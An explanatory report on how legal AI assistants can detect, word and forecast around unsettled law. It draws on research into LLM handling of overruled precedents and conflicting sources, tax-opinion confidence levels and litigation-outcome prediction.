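The circuits' decisions also aren't independent, since the Tenth Circuit's opinion in *Lockard* quotes the Eighth Circuit's in *Crist v. Focus Homes*. Counting individual cases is even worse than counting circuits, because a hundred Colorado trial rulings that follow *Lockard* would show only that trial judges there obey the Tenth Circuit.

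The majority view among courts is also a poor predictor of how the next court will rule. When the Supreme Court resolved circuit splits in its 2005 to 2010 terms, it agreed with the majority of circuits 51.5% of the time. In July 2026 the First Circuit held that "controlled substance" in the federal sentencing guidelines always means a substance that federal law controls, joining three circuits and disagreeing with seven (*United States v. Fulcar*).

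A lopsided count is still some evidence of which reasoning judges find convincing. An assistant can report it along with the reasons and dates, as long as the user doesn't mistake it for each side's chance of winning.

### What citators can and cannot show

The main commercial citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. Both use coloured symbols to warn of negative treatment, such as an overruling. Editors and software assign these symbols, so a recent decision may not have one yet.

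A citator's symbol applies to a whole case, even though a court may have overruled the case on only one point. A later decision can also invalidate an earlier one's reasoning without mentioning it. Because citators track citations, they may show no link between conflicting decisions from two circuits if neither decision cites the other.

An assistant might instead read the later opinion and work out what the court overruled. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this with 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority in the later case had explicitly overruled the earlier one. The researchers gave five models the full text of each later decision (median length 17,607 words). In three separate tasks, the models had to name every case the later decision overruled, confirm that it had overruled a particular case, and reject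 the impossible claim that the older case had overruled the newer one.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The models could answer the reversed question from the dates alone, so their high scores on it are weak evidence that they understood the opinions. The wording of the question also greatly affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all the overruled cases in 173 opinions, but when given the name and asked to confirm the overruling, it did so for only 100 and answered "unknown" for 131. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. The denials are more dangerous because a lawyer who sees "unknown" will probably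 check, but one who is told that a case has not been overruled may cite it.

Some answers were also incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, but one model named only one of them. Every model did worse on older opinions. GPT-5 was right on 82% of opinions since 1954 but 35% of those before 1882, though only 17 pairs were that old.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But the test was easier than real research because Zhang and colleagues excluded implicit overrulings and always supplied the overruling decision. An assistant should use a citator to find the later case, then quote the sentence that overrules the earlier one so a person can check it.

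### Storing conflicts as links between cases

*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) proposes recording conflicts between precedents in advance, so that the system does not have to find them again for each question. The design is for Indian law. A language model reads each judgment and extracts its issues, rules, reasoning and conclusion. A database then stores the judgments as points in a network, joined by labelled links. One label records that two cases conflict, the type of conflict and whether it is unresolved. Another records that a larger bench has resolved the conflict.

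When a user asks a question, the program retrieves cases from the network and a language model drafts an answer from them. A separate component, the Verifier, then looks up every case and statute the draft cites and returns one of four results:

- **Valid:** the sources exist in the network, and it records no overruling or conflict.
- **Invalid:** the network does not support the answer.
- **Stale:** the answer cites a repealed statute.
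- **Conflict:** two of the cited cases have an unresolved conflict.

The model can revise an invalid or stale answer twice before the system abstains. If an answer contains a conflict, the system shows the user the answer along with the type of conflict, a note that the conflict is unresolved, and a confidence rating of "low".

The design is promising because it reports conflicts, but the tests were tiny, with only 51 judgments in the network. Seven of ten queries timed out on an ordinary computer, and only one of the other three produced citations to check. In a separate test, the Verifier accepted eight real case names and rejected two invented ones. Bose did not measure how often the system detects genuine conflicts, which would require pairs of judgments that people had already labelled.

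The Verifier checks for conflicts only among the cases that an answer cites, so an answer that cites only one side can pass as valid. The retrieval step also checks its candidate cases for conflicts, which may catch some of these answers. A safer design would follow every conflict link from each cited case, including links to cases the answer doesn't mention.

A US version would also have to identify which court the user is in. The conflict between *Bivens* and *Lockard* is unresolved, but *Bivens* controls in Detroit, so a low-confidence answer would mislead a cashier there.

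### When a model reports only one version

Even if retrieval finds both sides, the model may leave one out. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, inserted two contradictory sentences into collections of news articles. For example, the sentences gave different names for the original singer of an invented band. The researchers then asked twelve models for the name. With about 1,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials. With about 25,000 words, it gave both names in 13 trials. No model gave both names in more than 1% of trials at either length.

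The prompt asked for only a full name, and the researchers set the reasoning models to minimal effort. Both choices discouraged the models from mentioning a conflict. In a smaller test without the name-only instruction, the models reported more conflicts but still missed most of them. News about a band is simpler than law, and a model that reasons longer might do better. Still, models also scored lower where authorities conflict on Legal Research Bench, a test of AI legal research.

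Östling and Kurfalı cite earlier work in which models favoured repeated information, sometimes even over a more credible source. A search that returns nine trial-court opinions on one side and a single appellate decision on the other could therefore lead a model to favour the weaker authority. Grouping the results by court and rank before the model reads them should reduce this risk.

Telling the model to look for contradictions helps too. In a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues that Östling and Kurfalı cite, leading models given that instruction found about 60% of inserted contradictions. In documents with naturally occurring contradictions, only about half of what they flagged was correct. An assistant should therefore check retrieved documents for conflicts before drafting an answer, then test whether each conflict is real.

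## Wording an answer when the law is open

Once an assistant has found that a question is open in the user's court, it still has to write something the user can act on. A good answer has six parts:

1. The best current view, if there is one.
2. How strong that view is.
3. Why the question is open, such as a conflict between courts or the absence of any ruling.
4. The strongest argument on the other side, with its authority.
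5. The fact or ruling that would change the view.
6. The safer course in the meantime.

An assistant should put its conclusion first because many readers go no further. In *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion Standards*, Wood (2019) observes that most clients who receive formal opinions from US tax lawyers probably look at the conclusion first and may skip the analysis. If the authorities are evenly balanced, the assistant should say so in the conclusion.

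### One question, three answers

The gift tax dispute in *Williams v. Ely* makes a useful test because the Supreme Court later settled the point. Suppose that an assistant had existed in 1975, and a man in Massachusetts told it that he had known for years about his future share of two family trusts. He asks whether he will owe federal gift tax if he gives up the share now. A falsely certain answer might read:

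> No, you will not owe gift tax. You have a reasonable time to give up a share of a trust after it vests, and yours has not vested yet. See *Keinath v. Commissioner* (8th Cir. 1973).

A uselessly hedged answer might read:

> Giving up an interest in a trust can have tax consequences, depending on its terms, the timing and the applicable law. Courts may disagree, and the rules can change. It would be best to consult a qualified tax attorney before deciding.

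A good answer might read:

> You probably won't owe gift tax, but the question is close and you could lose. To avoid the tax, you must give up the share within a reasonable time, and courts disagree about when that time starts. In *Keinath v. Commissioner* (1973), the Eighth Circuit held that it starts when the share becomes definitely yours, which has not happened. But the Tax Court has twice held that it starts when you learn of the share, which would make you years too late. *Keinath* doesn't bind courts in Massachusetts, and the federal tax authority has not accepted it. A higher court could rule against you even after you sign. If you couldn't afford the tax, the safer choice is to keep the share for now. If you go ahead, filing a gift tax return would give the tax authority only three years to make a claim. This answer covers decisions up to June 1975. If you learned of either trust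 only recently, both rules may favour you. Roughly how much is your share worth? If the tax would be large, I suggest seeing a tax lawyer before you sign.

The first answer cites a real case correctly but gives the man no reason to think he is taking a risk. Every sentence in the second answer is true, but would be just as true of almost any question about trusts and tax. It omits that two courts have reached opposite results, and it advises him to see a lawyer without giving him anything specific to ask about.

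The third answer's "probably" is a judgment call. Another careful adviser might have leaned the other way because the Tax Court had ruled that way twice, and the Supreme Court adopted the Tax Court's rule in 1982. That answer would still have served the man well. If he had kept his share, he would have made no gift. If he had filed a return in 1975 and heard nothing for three years, the 1982 decision would have come too late to hurt him.

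When the user wants one line, an assistant can still include its view, the doubt and the precaution: "Probably not, but the Tax Court disagrees, so file a gift tax return to limit the risk."

### How tax lawyers grade confidence

Tax lawyers already use a graded set of terms to describe how strong a legal view is. UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) lists five levels, from "reasonable basis" up to "will". The levels matter because a US taxpayer who substantially understates their income tax may owe a penalty of 20% of the underpaid amount. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 1.6662-4 Substantial understatement of income tax*, that penalty generally does not apply to any item for which there was substantial authority.

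The middle column of this table summarises the regulations, and the last gives the percentages that Wood reports as common among practitioners.

| Level | What the regulations require | Chance of success, by convention |
|---|---|---|
| Will | Not defined | 90% or more |
| Should | Not defined | about 60% or more |
| More likely than not | A likelihood above 50% that the position would be upheld | above 50% |
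| Substantial authority | Supporting authorities that are substantial in weight compared with the contrary ones | about 40% |
| Reasonable basis | A reasonable foundation in at least one recognised authority; a merely arguable position fails | about 1 in 3 |

Only "more likely than not" has an official percentage. Smith, in *Tax opinion confidence levels*, notes that "should" has no direct connection to the tax code or regulations, and The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* confirms that "substantial authority" has no official percentage. The conventional percentages also vary by source. For "reasonable basis", Wood gives about one in three, Wood LLP's *Seven Reasons* gives 20% or 25%, and *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* gives 10% to 20%.

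The method behind the levels is more useful to an assistant than the percentages. To decide whether substantial authority exists, an adviser must weigh both supporting and contrary authorities, and there may be substantial authority for both sides. A ruling that explains its reasoning normally carries more weight than one that only announces a result. Treatises, articles and other lawyers' opinions do not count as authority, although the cases they rely on may. The taxpayer's own belief and the chance that nobody will audit the return are irrelevant.

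The regulation also covers the kind of conflict Ralph Williams faced. If a circuit court rejects a Tax Court decision, that decision remains authority for taxpayers whose appeals would go to a different circuit. If this income tax test had applied to gift tax in 1975, a Massachusetts adviser could plausibly have found substantial authority on both sides.

Each level also has a practical consequence. A professional who prepares a return can usually rely on substantial authority, but can rely on a reasonable basis only if the return discloses the position. Tax shelter positions must meet the higher "more likely than not" standard. An assistant can likewise connect its stated confidence to a decision by saying whether a position is strong enough to sign, strong enough to sign with a precaution, or too weak to act on.

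The labels suit only specialists. By convention, "substantial authority" describes a position that will probably lose, though the term sounds reassuring. Wood warns that some clients don't realise the words indicate a standard at all. An assistant can use the term when writing for a tax lawyer, but for anyone else it should write something like "you would probably lose if the tax authority challenged this, but you probably wouldn't owe a penalty".

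Wood also describes how clients ask for stronger conclusions, cross out worrying passages in drafts, and shop among advisers for the level of confidence they want. Two competent advisers may differ between "more likely than not" and "should", but if one concludes "reasonable basis" and the other "will", one of them has probably got the facts or the law wrong. Wood thinks it looks bad to raise the level without a new decision or fact. Assistants need the same discipline, since Suttle and Lillis found that many models switch sides after reading one party's argument. An assistant should change its stated confidence only when the user supplies a fact, authority or argument that it had not already considered.

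One-sided advice can fail to protect the client who relies on it. A client who wants to avoid a penalty by pointing to a lawyer's advice needs advice that took account of all the pertinent facts, including bad ones. Wood LLP's *Tax Opinions The SEC Way* recommends that an opinion cover the authority for and against a position, and insists that it reach some conclusion.

### Words and numbers

People disagree widely about what ordinary probability words mean. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's intelligence estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official understood them to be much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what likelihood they had meant, their answers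 ranged from 20% to 80%.

Defining a probability term does not ensure that readers will interpret it as defined. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked members of the public to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Readers tended to give lower figures, even with the definitions available. Their interpretations were closer to the official meaning when the sentence included the numerical range alongside the term.

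These studies concerned intelligence and climate science, but there is no obvious reason legal readers would avoid the same confusion. "You have a good argument" could easily mean a 40% chance to the lawyer who writes it and 80% to the client. An assistant can reduce the risk by adding a numerical range to the probability word, as in "probably (roughly 60% to 70%)".

A numerical probability helps most when the user has to compare a risk with a cost, such as a settlement offer or the price of a precaution. It also helps when a plan depends on several unsettled points. If a claim succeeds only if the user wins two independent points, and the chance of winning each is 70%, the chance of winning both is 49%. A reader told that both points are "likely" might not realise that the claim is slightly more likely to fail than succeed.

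An unsupported percentage does harm, so if the search was limited, the assistant should leave the percentage out and describe what is missing. A figure such as 67% also implies more precision than four conflicting opinions can support. The assistant must say what any figure measures, because the chance that a court would accept an interpretation of the law differs from the chance that the user would win, which also depends on the evidence and the judge.

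### Should the assistant pick a side?

Nanda and colleagues argue that a system should sometimes decline to resolve a legal conflict, a capacity they call "formal irresolution". They propose three types of output: a determinate answer, a structured account of competing obligations, and an acknowledgement that the research may be incomplete.

The example of researchers collecting marine genetic material under three overlapping treaties needs all three outputs. The treaty on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction clearly requires states to notify an international clearing-house before the collection, so the system can give a determinate answer on that point. Whether the Indigenous community that helped the researchers must receive a share of the benefits is contested. The Nagoya Protocol requires such sharing but does not cover knowledge about genetic resources from beyond national jurisdiction,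 and the biodiversity treaty does not resolve how the two relate. The system should set out both sets of obligations and label their interaction as contested.

The third output addresses a weakness in the search. Nanda and colleagues built a database of 377 treaty provisions, recording who owes each duty and to whom, and tested four language models on fifteen questions. About three-quarters of the provisions the best model retrieved were relevant (precision 0.77), but it missed nearly half of the relevant provisions (recall 0.53). Many of the missed duties applied only under overlapping conditions, and such duties are often contested.

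There is also an ethical case for leaving the question open. If a system chooses one reading of conflicting treaties without saying so, it takes that choice away from the states and communities entitled to make it. Small island states and Indigenous peoples often lack the legal staff to discover that another reading existed. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* makes a related objection to systems that replace the user's reasons with their own and present the result as neutral, but it accepts that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful.

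Most people who ask a legal question want a judgment, and a bare list of positions leaves the hardest part to them. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI on their own legal problems. Only 17.3% reported checking the output against another model, a legal source or a professional. In 19.6% of the discussions, the user asked the forum to assess the advice before deciding what to do. Some people may have checked without mentioning it, and Reddit users who post about AI are not typical litigants. Even so, few people in this position seem equipped to read two appellate opinions and decide which is better reasoned.

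Both arguments are sound, but for different decisions. In the treaty example, governments may still negotiate what the rule should be, and an early AI answer could tilt the negotiation. A tenant with an ambiguous lease isn't deciding what the rule should be. A judge will interpret the lease if the dispute gets that far, and the tenant only has to decide whether to pay, negotiate or fight. An assistant can say which reading is stronger and still leave that decision to the tenant, provided it also describes the other reading. An assistant should therefore usually give a view and show the conflict. It should describe the conflict without giving a view when the materials support neither side, or when the user has the authority to choose the rule.

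### Specific warnings and standing disclaimers

Nanda and colleagues suggest two ways to tell users that research may be incomplete. The system could display a default message saying that its results may be partial. It could also check the cross-references in the articles it retrieves and flag any cited article missing from the results. They consider the default message more fundamental, but the flag seems more useful to a reader because it identifies something to look up.

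A standing notice about the source of advice may also do little to make readers cautious. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people in the UK answers to 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law. Each person saw nine answers by lawyers and nine by ChatGPT, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each. Half the participants saw a label naming each answer's source.

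Without labels, participants preferred ChatGPT's advice, rating it 7.23 against 6.74 for the lawyers'. A second experiment with 78 people found the same preference, but with a smaller gap. With labels, ChatGPT's advice scored 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, too close to show a preference. The labels removed the gap mainly because ratings of the lawyers' advice rose, while ratings of the AI advice did not fall.

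These experiments give developers reason to doubt that a "written by AI" label will make people careful. They don't show that disclaimers never work, because a label is milder than a warning about errors and the participants had no real money or home at risk. The gift tax answer above puts its warning in the first sentence and explains it in terms of the man's own trusts. A developer can also keep the general notice, since it takes little effort to include, but should not count it as disclosing that a legal question is open.

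### Writing for a self-represented litigant

Readers' preferences are a poor guide to good wording. In one question that Schneiders and colleagues used, a landlord had orally agreed to a dog and later relied on a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT replied that the earlier consent "could constitute a waiver or variation" and that the outcome depended on the agreement and the relevant laws. The lawyer said that, under the law at the time, the argument was hard to make, especially if the lease allowed changes only in writing, but possible if the lease had no such term.

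The lawyer's version is more informative because the tenant learns which clause to look for. But much of it is about deeds and property statutes, and it includes no next step. A better answer for the tenant would keep the lawyer's grading, put it in plain words, and recommend gathering any messages in which the landlord agreed to the dog.

Owens and colleagues found that people acted on AI advice because it looked lawyer-like and felt reassuring. An assistant will inevitably sound fluent, but it can avoid using formal legal language to make a weak point look strong. It can be kind to a tenant facing eviction without implying that they will win.

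In 77.1% of the accounts, AI had drafted a letter or document, and some users said a formal letter made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. One landlord waived a fee within minutes. A letter may state the user's position firmly even when the law is open, as a lawyer's letter would. But the assistant should tell the user, outside the letter, what the other side's answer is, so the user doesn't take the firm wording as a sign that the claim is strong.

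The assistant should also ask whether the other side has a lawyer, because a lawyer is more likely than an unrepresented person to find contrary authority. If they do, the answer should make the open point more prominent. Users reported a favourable outcome in 50.0% of disputes with another unrepresented person and 25.8% of disputes with a represented one, though the groups were small and the disputes may have differed in other ways.

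Advice to "check this with someone" should be specific. On the technology forums in the Reddit study, supportive replies outnumbered sceptical ones by 1.4 to 1, and posts drew about 38 reactions on average. The legal forums were far more sceptical but averaged only 2.5 reactions per post. A user who posts an AI answer on a technology forum may therefore get encouragement instead of a correction. The assistant could suggest a legal aid office or law school clinic and write out the question to ask there. In the gift tax example, the user could ask, "Has any court covering Massachusetts followed *Keinath*?"

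People also differ in how much they trust legal AI. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, one respondent would never rely on AI in a legal dispute, while another thought it could help by pointing out things a person had overlooked. An answer that names its authorities and its weakest point gives both something to check.

### Writing for a lawyer

An answer for a lawyer needs the same six parts with different emphasis. On the gift tax question, the assistant could begin by saying that *Keinath* supports the client, that the Tax Court has twice ruled the other way, and that its search found no First Circuit decision. It should then give quotations with page references, the procedural stage of each case, and the databases it searched. It can leave out the explanation of binding authority, but it should include any adverse decision, even one that is easy to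 distinguish.

The assistant should still give its own view but keep it clearly separate from what the courts held, because the lawyer may disagree with it. It can also draft a plain paragraph for the client stating the risk and the precaution.

### What the screen should show

The layout of an answer affects whether users notice that the law is open. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman criticize ordinary chat programs for showing one final answer from one model. Seeing a single answer first can anchor a reader's judgment, even if the answer is poor. They suspect that judges will turn to AI mainly in hard cases, where a single answer is least suitable, although nobody has yet tested this.

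Nielsen and colleagues take their example from the insurance dispute in which Judge Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". He reported that both models he tried indicated that it might be. In March 2025, the researchers put the question ten times each to GPT-4 and to Gemini 1.5, a successor to one of the models Newsom tried. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice, while Gemini leaned towards no all ten times. The researchers used ChainForge, a free research tool that sends a question to several models at once and saves every response. An experimental extension highlights similar sentences across the responses to show where they agree and differ.

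This would help a judge or researcher examine how a model behaves. It suits ordinary legal advice less well, because twenty responses are more to read and the tests of repeated questions showed that agreement among them is weak evidence that the law is settled. Nielsen and colleagues themselves cite evidence that consistent wrong answers can make people doubt their own correct beliefs. For most users, the screen should compare legal positions, with the authority for each, rather than samples from models.

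*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* suggests placing interpretations side by side with short reasons, or offering a control that switches between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". If the default is a best guess that hides the conflict, users who don't know the question is open have no reason to switch. A safer design would show the best view and its strength by default, note that a serious contrary argument exists, and put the longer comparison behind the control.

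Forms that allow only yes or no create a similar problem before the assistant gives an answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes research by Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky on the US tax authority's online assistant, which asks taxpayers questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". A person with an unusual expense must choose yes or no, and may learn only later that courts disagree about such expenses. An "I'm not sure" option would let the program ask what the expense was for, then explain which facts courts have treated as important.

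## Predicting how a case will end, or declining to

After an assistant explains that the law is unsettled, many users will ask, "Will I win?" Answering requires an outcome forecast, a statement of how likely a court is to decide the case a particular way. That likelihood depends partly on the law, but also on the evidence, the judge, and whether the other side contests the case.

A case can be hard to predict even when the law is settled. The Denver cashier whose manager ignored her complaint has settled law on her side, but she may lose if the manager denies that she complained and nobody else heard her. Some cases are also predictable while the law is still open. Dorothy Bivens would probably have lost under either test for harassment by customers, so an assistant could have predicted her loss even in a circuit that had not chosen between the tests.

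An assistant should explain what the law is separately from how the case will probably end, even when the user asks only about winning. Some lawyers would treat these as one question. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, defined the law as a prediction of what courts will do. But a forecast can come true for reasons that have little to do with legal merit, such as a defendant never responding to the claim. If an assistant presents "people in your position usually lose" as a statement of law, a defendant with a good defence may give up.

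### How predictable civil lawsuits are

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, by Lera and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on ordinary lawsuits. It covers a random sample of 102,721 civil lawsuits that began between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts across twelve US states. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled 34%. Lera and colleagues based each forecast only on what was on the record at the time. Many earlier studies gave the computer information that only became available with the decision, such as the judge's findings of fact, which made forecasting look easier than it is.

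A language model first answered a fixed set of questions about each of 835,190 filings and court orders. Other software compared each filing with earlier cases and recorded how often plaintiffs had won the most similar ones. A statistical model combined these win rates with the area of law, the type of court, the parties, and the track records of the judge and law firms. It gave a probability for each of the three outcomes. The researchers trained it on the oldest 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

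The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61% of filings, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. When the model gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and for losses it was right 95% of the time. But it made such confident forecasts for only about one filing in twenty, and its forecasts in the middle of the probability range were right about half the time. These figures count filings, so a lawsuit with many documents counts more than one with few.

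Disputes over business and corporate matters, intellectual property, and property were the hardest to predict, and tort cases, which include most claims for accidental injury, were the easiest. Cases with a corporation on either side were harder to predict than those between individuals, and federal cases were harder than state ones. A forecast would likely be more reliable for a person hurt in a car accident than for a company suing a rival over a patent.

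Extra information helped least on the filings that were hardest to predict. The researchers compared their full model with a simpler one that ignored the text of the filings and the records of judges and firms. When the two disagreed about the most predictable filings, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. On the least predictable filings, they were right about equally often. Among cases of similar length, forecasts also didn't become more certain as a case went on. The parties may learn a good deal in private, but an assistant that reads only the public record shouldn't promise that a hard case will look clearer in six months.

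An uncertain forecast doesn't show that the law is unsettled, because the deciding evidence may be missing from the record. The outcome data is also flawed, because the researchers counted a case as a loss for the plaintiff if the record mentioned only a dismissal, even if the defendant had privately paid to settle it. If an assistant told a user that "plaintiffs lose 44% of cases", that figure would include some plaintiffs who were paid settlements.

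### Forecasting the Supreme Court

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) adapted an open-weight language model to predict each US Supreme Court justice's vote from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. After training on the terms that began in 2010 through 2023, the model correctly predicted the result in 82% of 56 cases from the next term. Human forecasters in FantasySCOTUS, an online contest, got 76% right.

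The Court reverses most of the decisions it agrees to review, so guessing "reverse" every time would have scored 73%. The model scored 82%, which is five more correct predictions out of 56. It identified only seven of the fifteen decisions that the Court affirmed, so it would be much less useful than its overall score suggests to a client who won in the lower court and wants to know whether that ruling will be upheld.

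The model's probabilities were more impressive. Whenever it gave a result at least a 75% chance, that result occurred, although one term is a small sample. Human forecasters still did better on individual votes, getting 81% right against the model's 74%, but they had the advantage of being able to read commentary and wait until just before the decision.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on every argued case from the term that began in October 2025. It concluded that the usual accuracy measures overstated the models' skill, because much of their success on individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment. For example, if a model predicts a 6–3 reversal along ideological lines and the Court reverses unanimously, the model gets the result and six of the nine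 votes right even though it has misunderstood the case.

The four models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. Similarly, Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* reports that a popular AI model, given the briefs from the 2024–25 term, predicted unanimity in 21% of cases, while the justices were unanimous in 42%. Newer models may do better, but a user with a technical argument in a politically charged case should be wary of a forecast that mentions only the judges' politics.

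Agreement between products is weak evidence that their prediction is right. National Law Review published an experiment on *Chatrie v. United States*, a dispute about a police warrant for phone location data. After oral argument, three commercial legal AI products all predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. But the Court usually reverses, so three systems that used only that fact would also have agreed.

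### How well lawyers forecast

A user who distrusts an AI forecast may ask a lawyer instead, but lawyers' forecasts are often poor. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers about a case each was handling. The lawyers named the minimum result they were aiming for and estimated their chance of getting it. The average estimate was 64%, and 57% of the lawyers met or exceeded their goal.

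Confident lawyers were the furthest off. Among those who gave themselves a chance of 86% to 100%, about 70% succeeded, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Lawyers who gave low estimates, averaging 27%, succeeded 48% of the time. In civil cases, lawyers on both sides gave an average estimate of 65%. The defendants' lawyers were close, with 63% succeeding, but only 52% of the plaintiffs' lawyers did. (Both sides can succeed in the same case, because a settlement may satisfy both lawyers' minimum goals.)

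Experience did not reduce the lawyers' overconfidence, and neither did asking some of them to list reasons they might fail before giving an estimate. The lawyers' memories may be part of the problem. After the cases ended, 66% said they had met their goal, but only 57% had. People who misremember their forecasts have little chance to learn from them. Software can store every forecast unchanged, so developers can check an assistant's record if they can find out how the cases ended.

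Law firms seem cautious about AI forecasts. In *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool, Not for Reliable Forecasts*, Bardash reports a survey of AI and innovation leaders at 300 US firms in early 2026. 62% thought AI could predict case results accurately with some limitations, 17% thought it was not accurate enough, and the rest were unsure. Lawyers more often used the predictive tools to look for gaps in their strategy. That use is safer because a lawyer can check whether a suggested gap is real.

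### Why decided cases mislead

Forecasts rely on past cases, and the cases that courts decide are not typical of disputes. In 1984 the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why with a model of settlement. Suppose a plaintiff claims $200,000 and a trial would cost each side $30,000. If the plaintiff thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, she expects a trial to bring her $140,000 minus costs, so she will accept $110,000 or more. If the defendant puts her chance at 50%, he expects to lose $100,000 plus costs and will pay up to $130,000. They can settle anywhere between those figures. But if he puts her chance at 30%, he will pay no more than $90,000, and they go to trial.

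The two sides are most likely to disagree widely about who will win when the case is close, so clear disputes tend to settle before a judge can rule on them. Imagine 100 tenants who ask for their deposits back. Eighty have clear claims, and their landlords pay after one letter. The other twenty have doubtful claims and go to court, where ten win. The court records show a success rate of 50%, although 90 of the 100 tenants got their money. An assistant that relied on those records would tell a tenant with a clear claim that her chances were even.

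Uncontested cases can distort the figures in the other direction. In Lera and colleagues' data, only about a quarter of the most predictable filings came from cases that settled, compared with more than half at low to intermediate levels of uncertainty. They suggest that many clear cases end without a real contest, as when a defendant never responds and the court enters judgment by default. If a debt collector wins 95% of its cases in some court, most of those wins may be against defendants who never responded. A person who turns up with proof of payment has a much better chance than the figure implies.

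The Supreme Court also filters cases by choosing which ones to hear, often because the justices doubt the ruling below. Its high reversal rate is therefore very little help in predicting an ordinary appeal. Stiglitz used the model's forecasts to test Priest and Klein's theory, since a 50% success rate could equally come from a mix of certain winners and certain losers. Few cases looked certain in advance. The average forecast chance of reversal was 65%, a little above even, as one would expect of a court that picks cases it may want to reverse.

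### When to forecast and when to decline

An assistant should give a numerical forecast only if four conditions hold. If any of them doesn't, the assistant can usually offer something else useful.

| Condition | What to offer if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Enough comparable cases, with known outcomes | The possible results and the best argument for each |
| The facts that matter | A list of the facts that would decide the case and how to prove them |
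| A tested record of calibration on this kind of case | A view in words, with the reasons for it |
| A decision that depends on the forecast | The next step and its deadline |

Unsettled law often doesn't meet the first condition. The results of similar cases were the strongest guide in the forecasts by Lera and colleagues, and a question of first impression may have no similar cases. An assistant can then judge which legal argument is stronger, as it would in any answer on unsettled law, without converting that judgment into a percentage chance of how the whole case will end.

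The second condition is hard to meet because the assistant normally hears only one side. It can ask what the opponent will say happened and which documents support each account. A forecast based only on the user's story is likely to be too favourable to the user, because one-sided material can sway a model.

Calibration in one setting doesn't carry over to another. A system that forecasts Supreme Court cases well has learned about nine particular judges and may do very badly in a local housing court. The developer should therefore check the system's past forecasts against actual outcomes in courts and types of case similar to the user's before the assistant shows a probability.

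When all four conditions hold, the assistant should say where the number comes from. For a deposit dispute it might write:

> Tenants have won 26 of the 40 similar claims this court has decided since 2021, not counting claims that settled. Your signed inspection report puts you in a stronger position than most of those tenants, so I'd put your chance of winning at roughly 65% to 80% if the case goes to a hearing.

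Describing the sample helps the tenant avoid unjustified expectations, which the rules on lawyers' advertising also guard against. It also lets her correct the description if it doesn't match her case, for example because her inspection report has no signature.

An assistant should be especially cautious about predicting how criminal cases will end. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty may lose years of freedom, and the evidence and the judge's approach to sentencing can matter more than any published rule. Stiglitz's model also did worst on criminal procedure, where it got six of ten cases right, possibly because people facing prison pursue arguments that a company would drop. The assistant can explain the charge and the court process, and help the defendant prepare questions for a defence lawyer or public defender.

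Forecasts can also discourage claims that deserve a hearing. Stiglitz warns that if people rely on forecasts too heavily, courts will see fewer of the unlikely cases through which the law adapts. If an assistant gives a claim a 15% chance and the main obstacle is an old precedent that a higher court could overrule, it should mention the precedent and that possibility. Most people would still drop the claim, but an advocacy group might want to bring it to challenge the precedent.

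### A settlement offer, worked through

Suppose a supplier is suing a customer for $200,000, and the case depends on a contract term that no court in the state has interpreted. The customer offers $70,000 to settle. Going to trial would cost the supplier another $30,000, win or lose. Her lawyer thinks she has an 80% chance of proving the facts. The supplier asks the assistant whether to accept.

She needs to win on both the facts and the law. If *p* is her chance on the legal point, and the two chances are independent, continuing is worth more than the offer on average only if:

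0.8 × *p* × $200,000 − $30,000 > $70,000

This simplifies to $160,000 × *p* > $100,000, so *p* must be greater than 62.5%. Money she has already spent on the case makes no difference, because she cannot recover it either way.

This threshold can be more useful than a single estimate of *p*. An assistant can rarely justify saying that her chance on an undecided point is 52% rather than 47%, but it may be able to defend a range, such as 40% to 60%. That whole range is below 62.5%, so the offer is better on average. If the range were 70% to 85%, continuing would be better.

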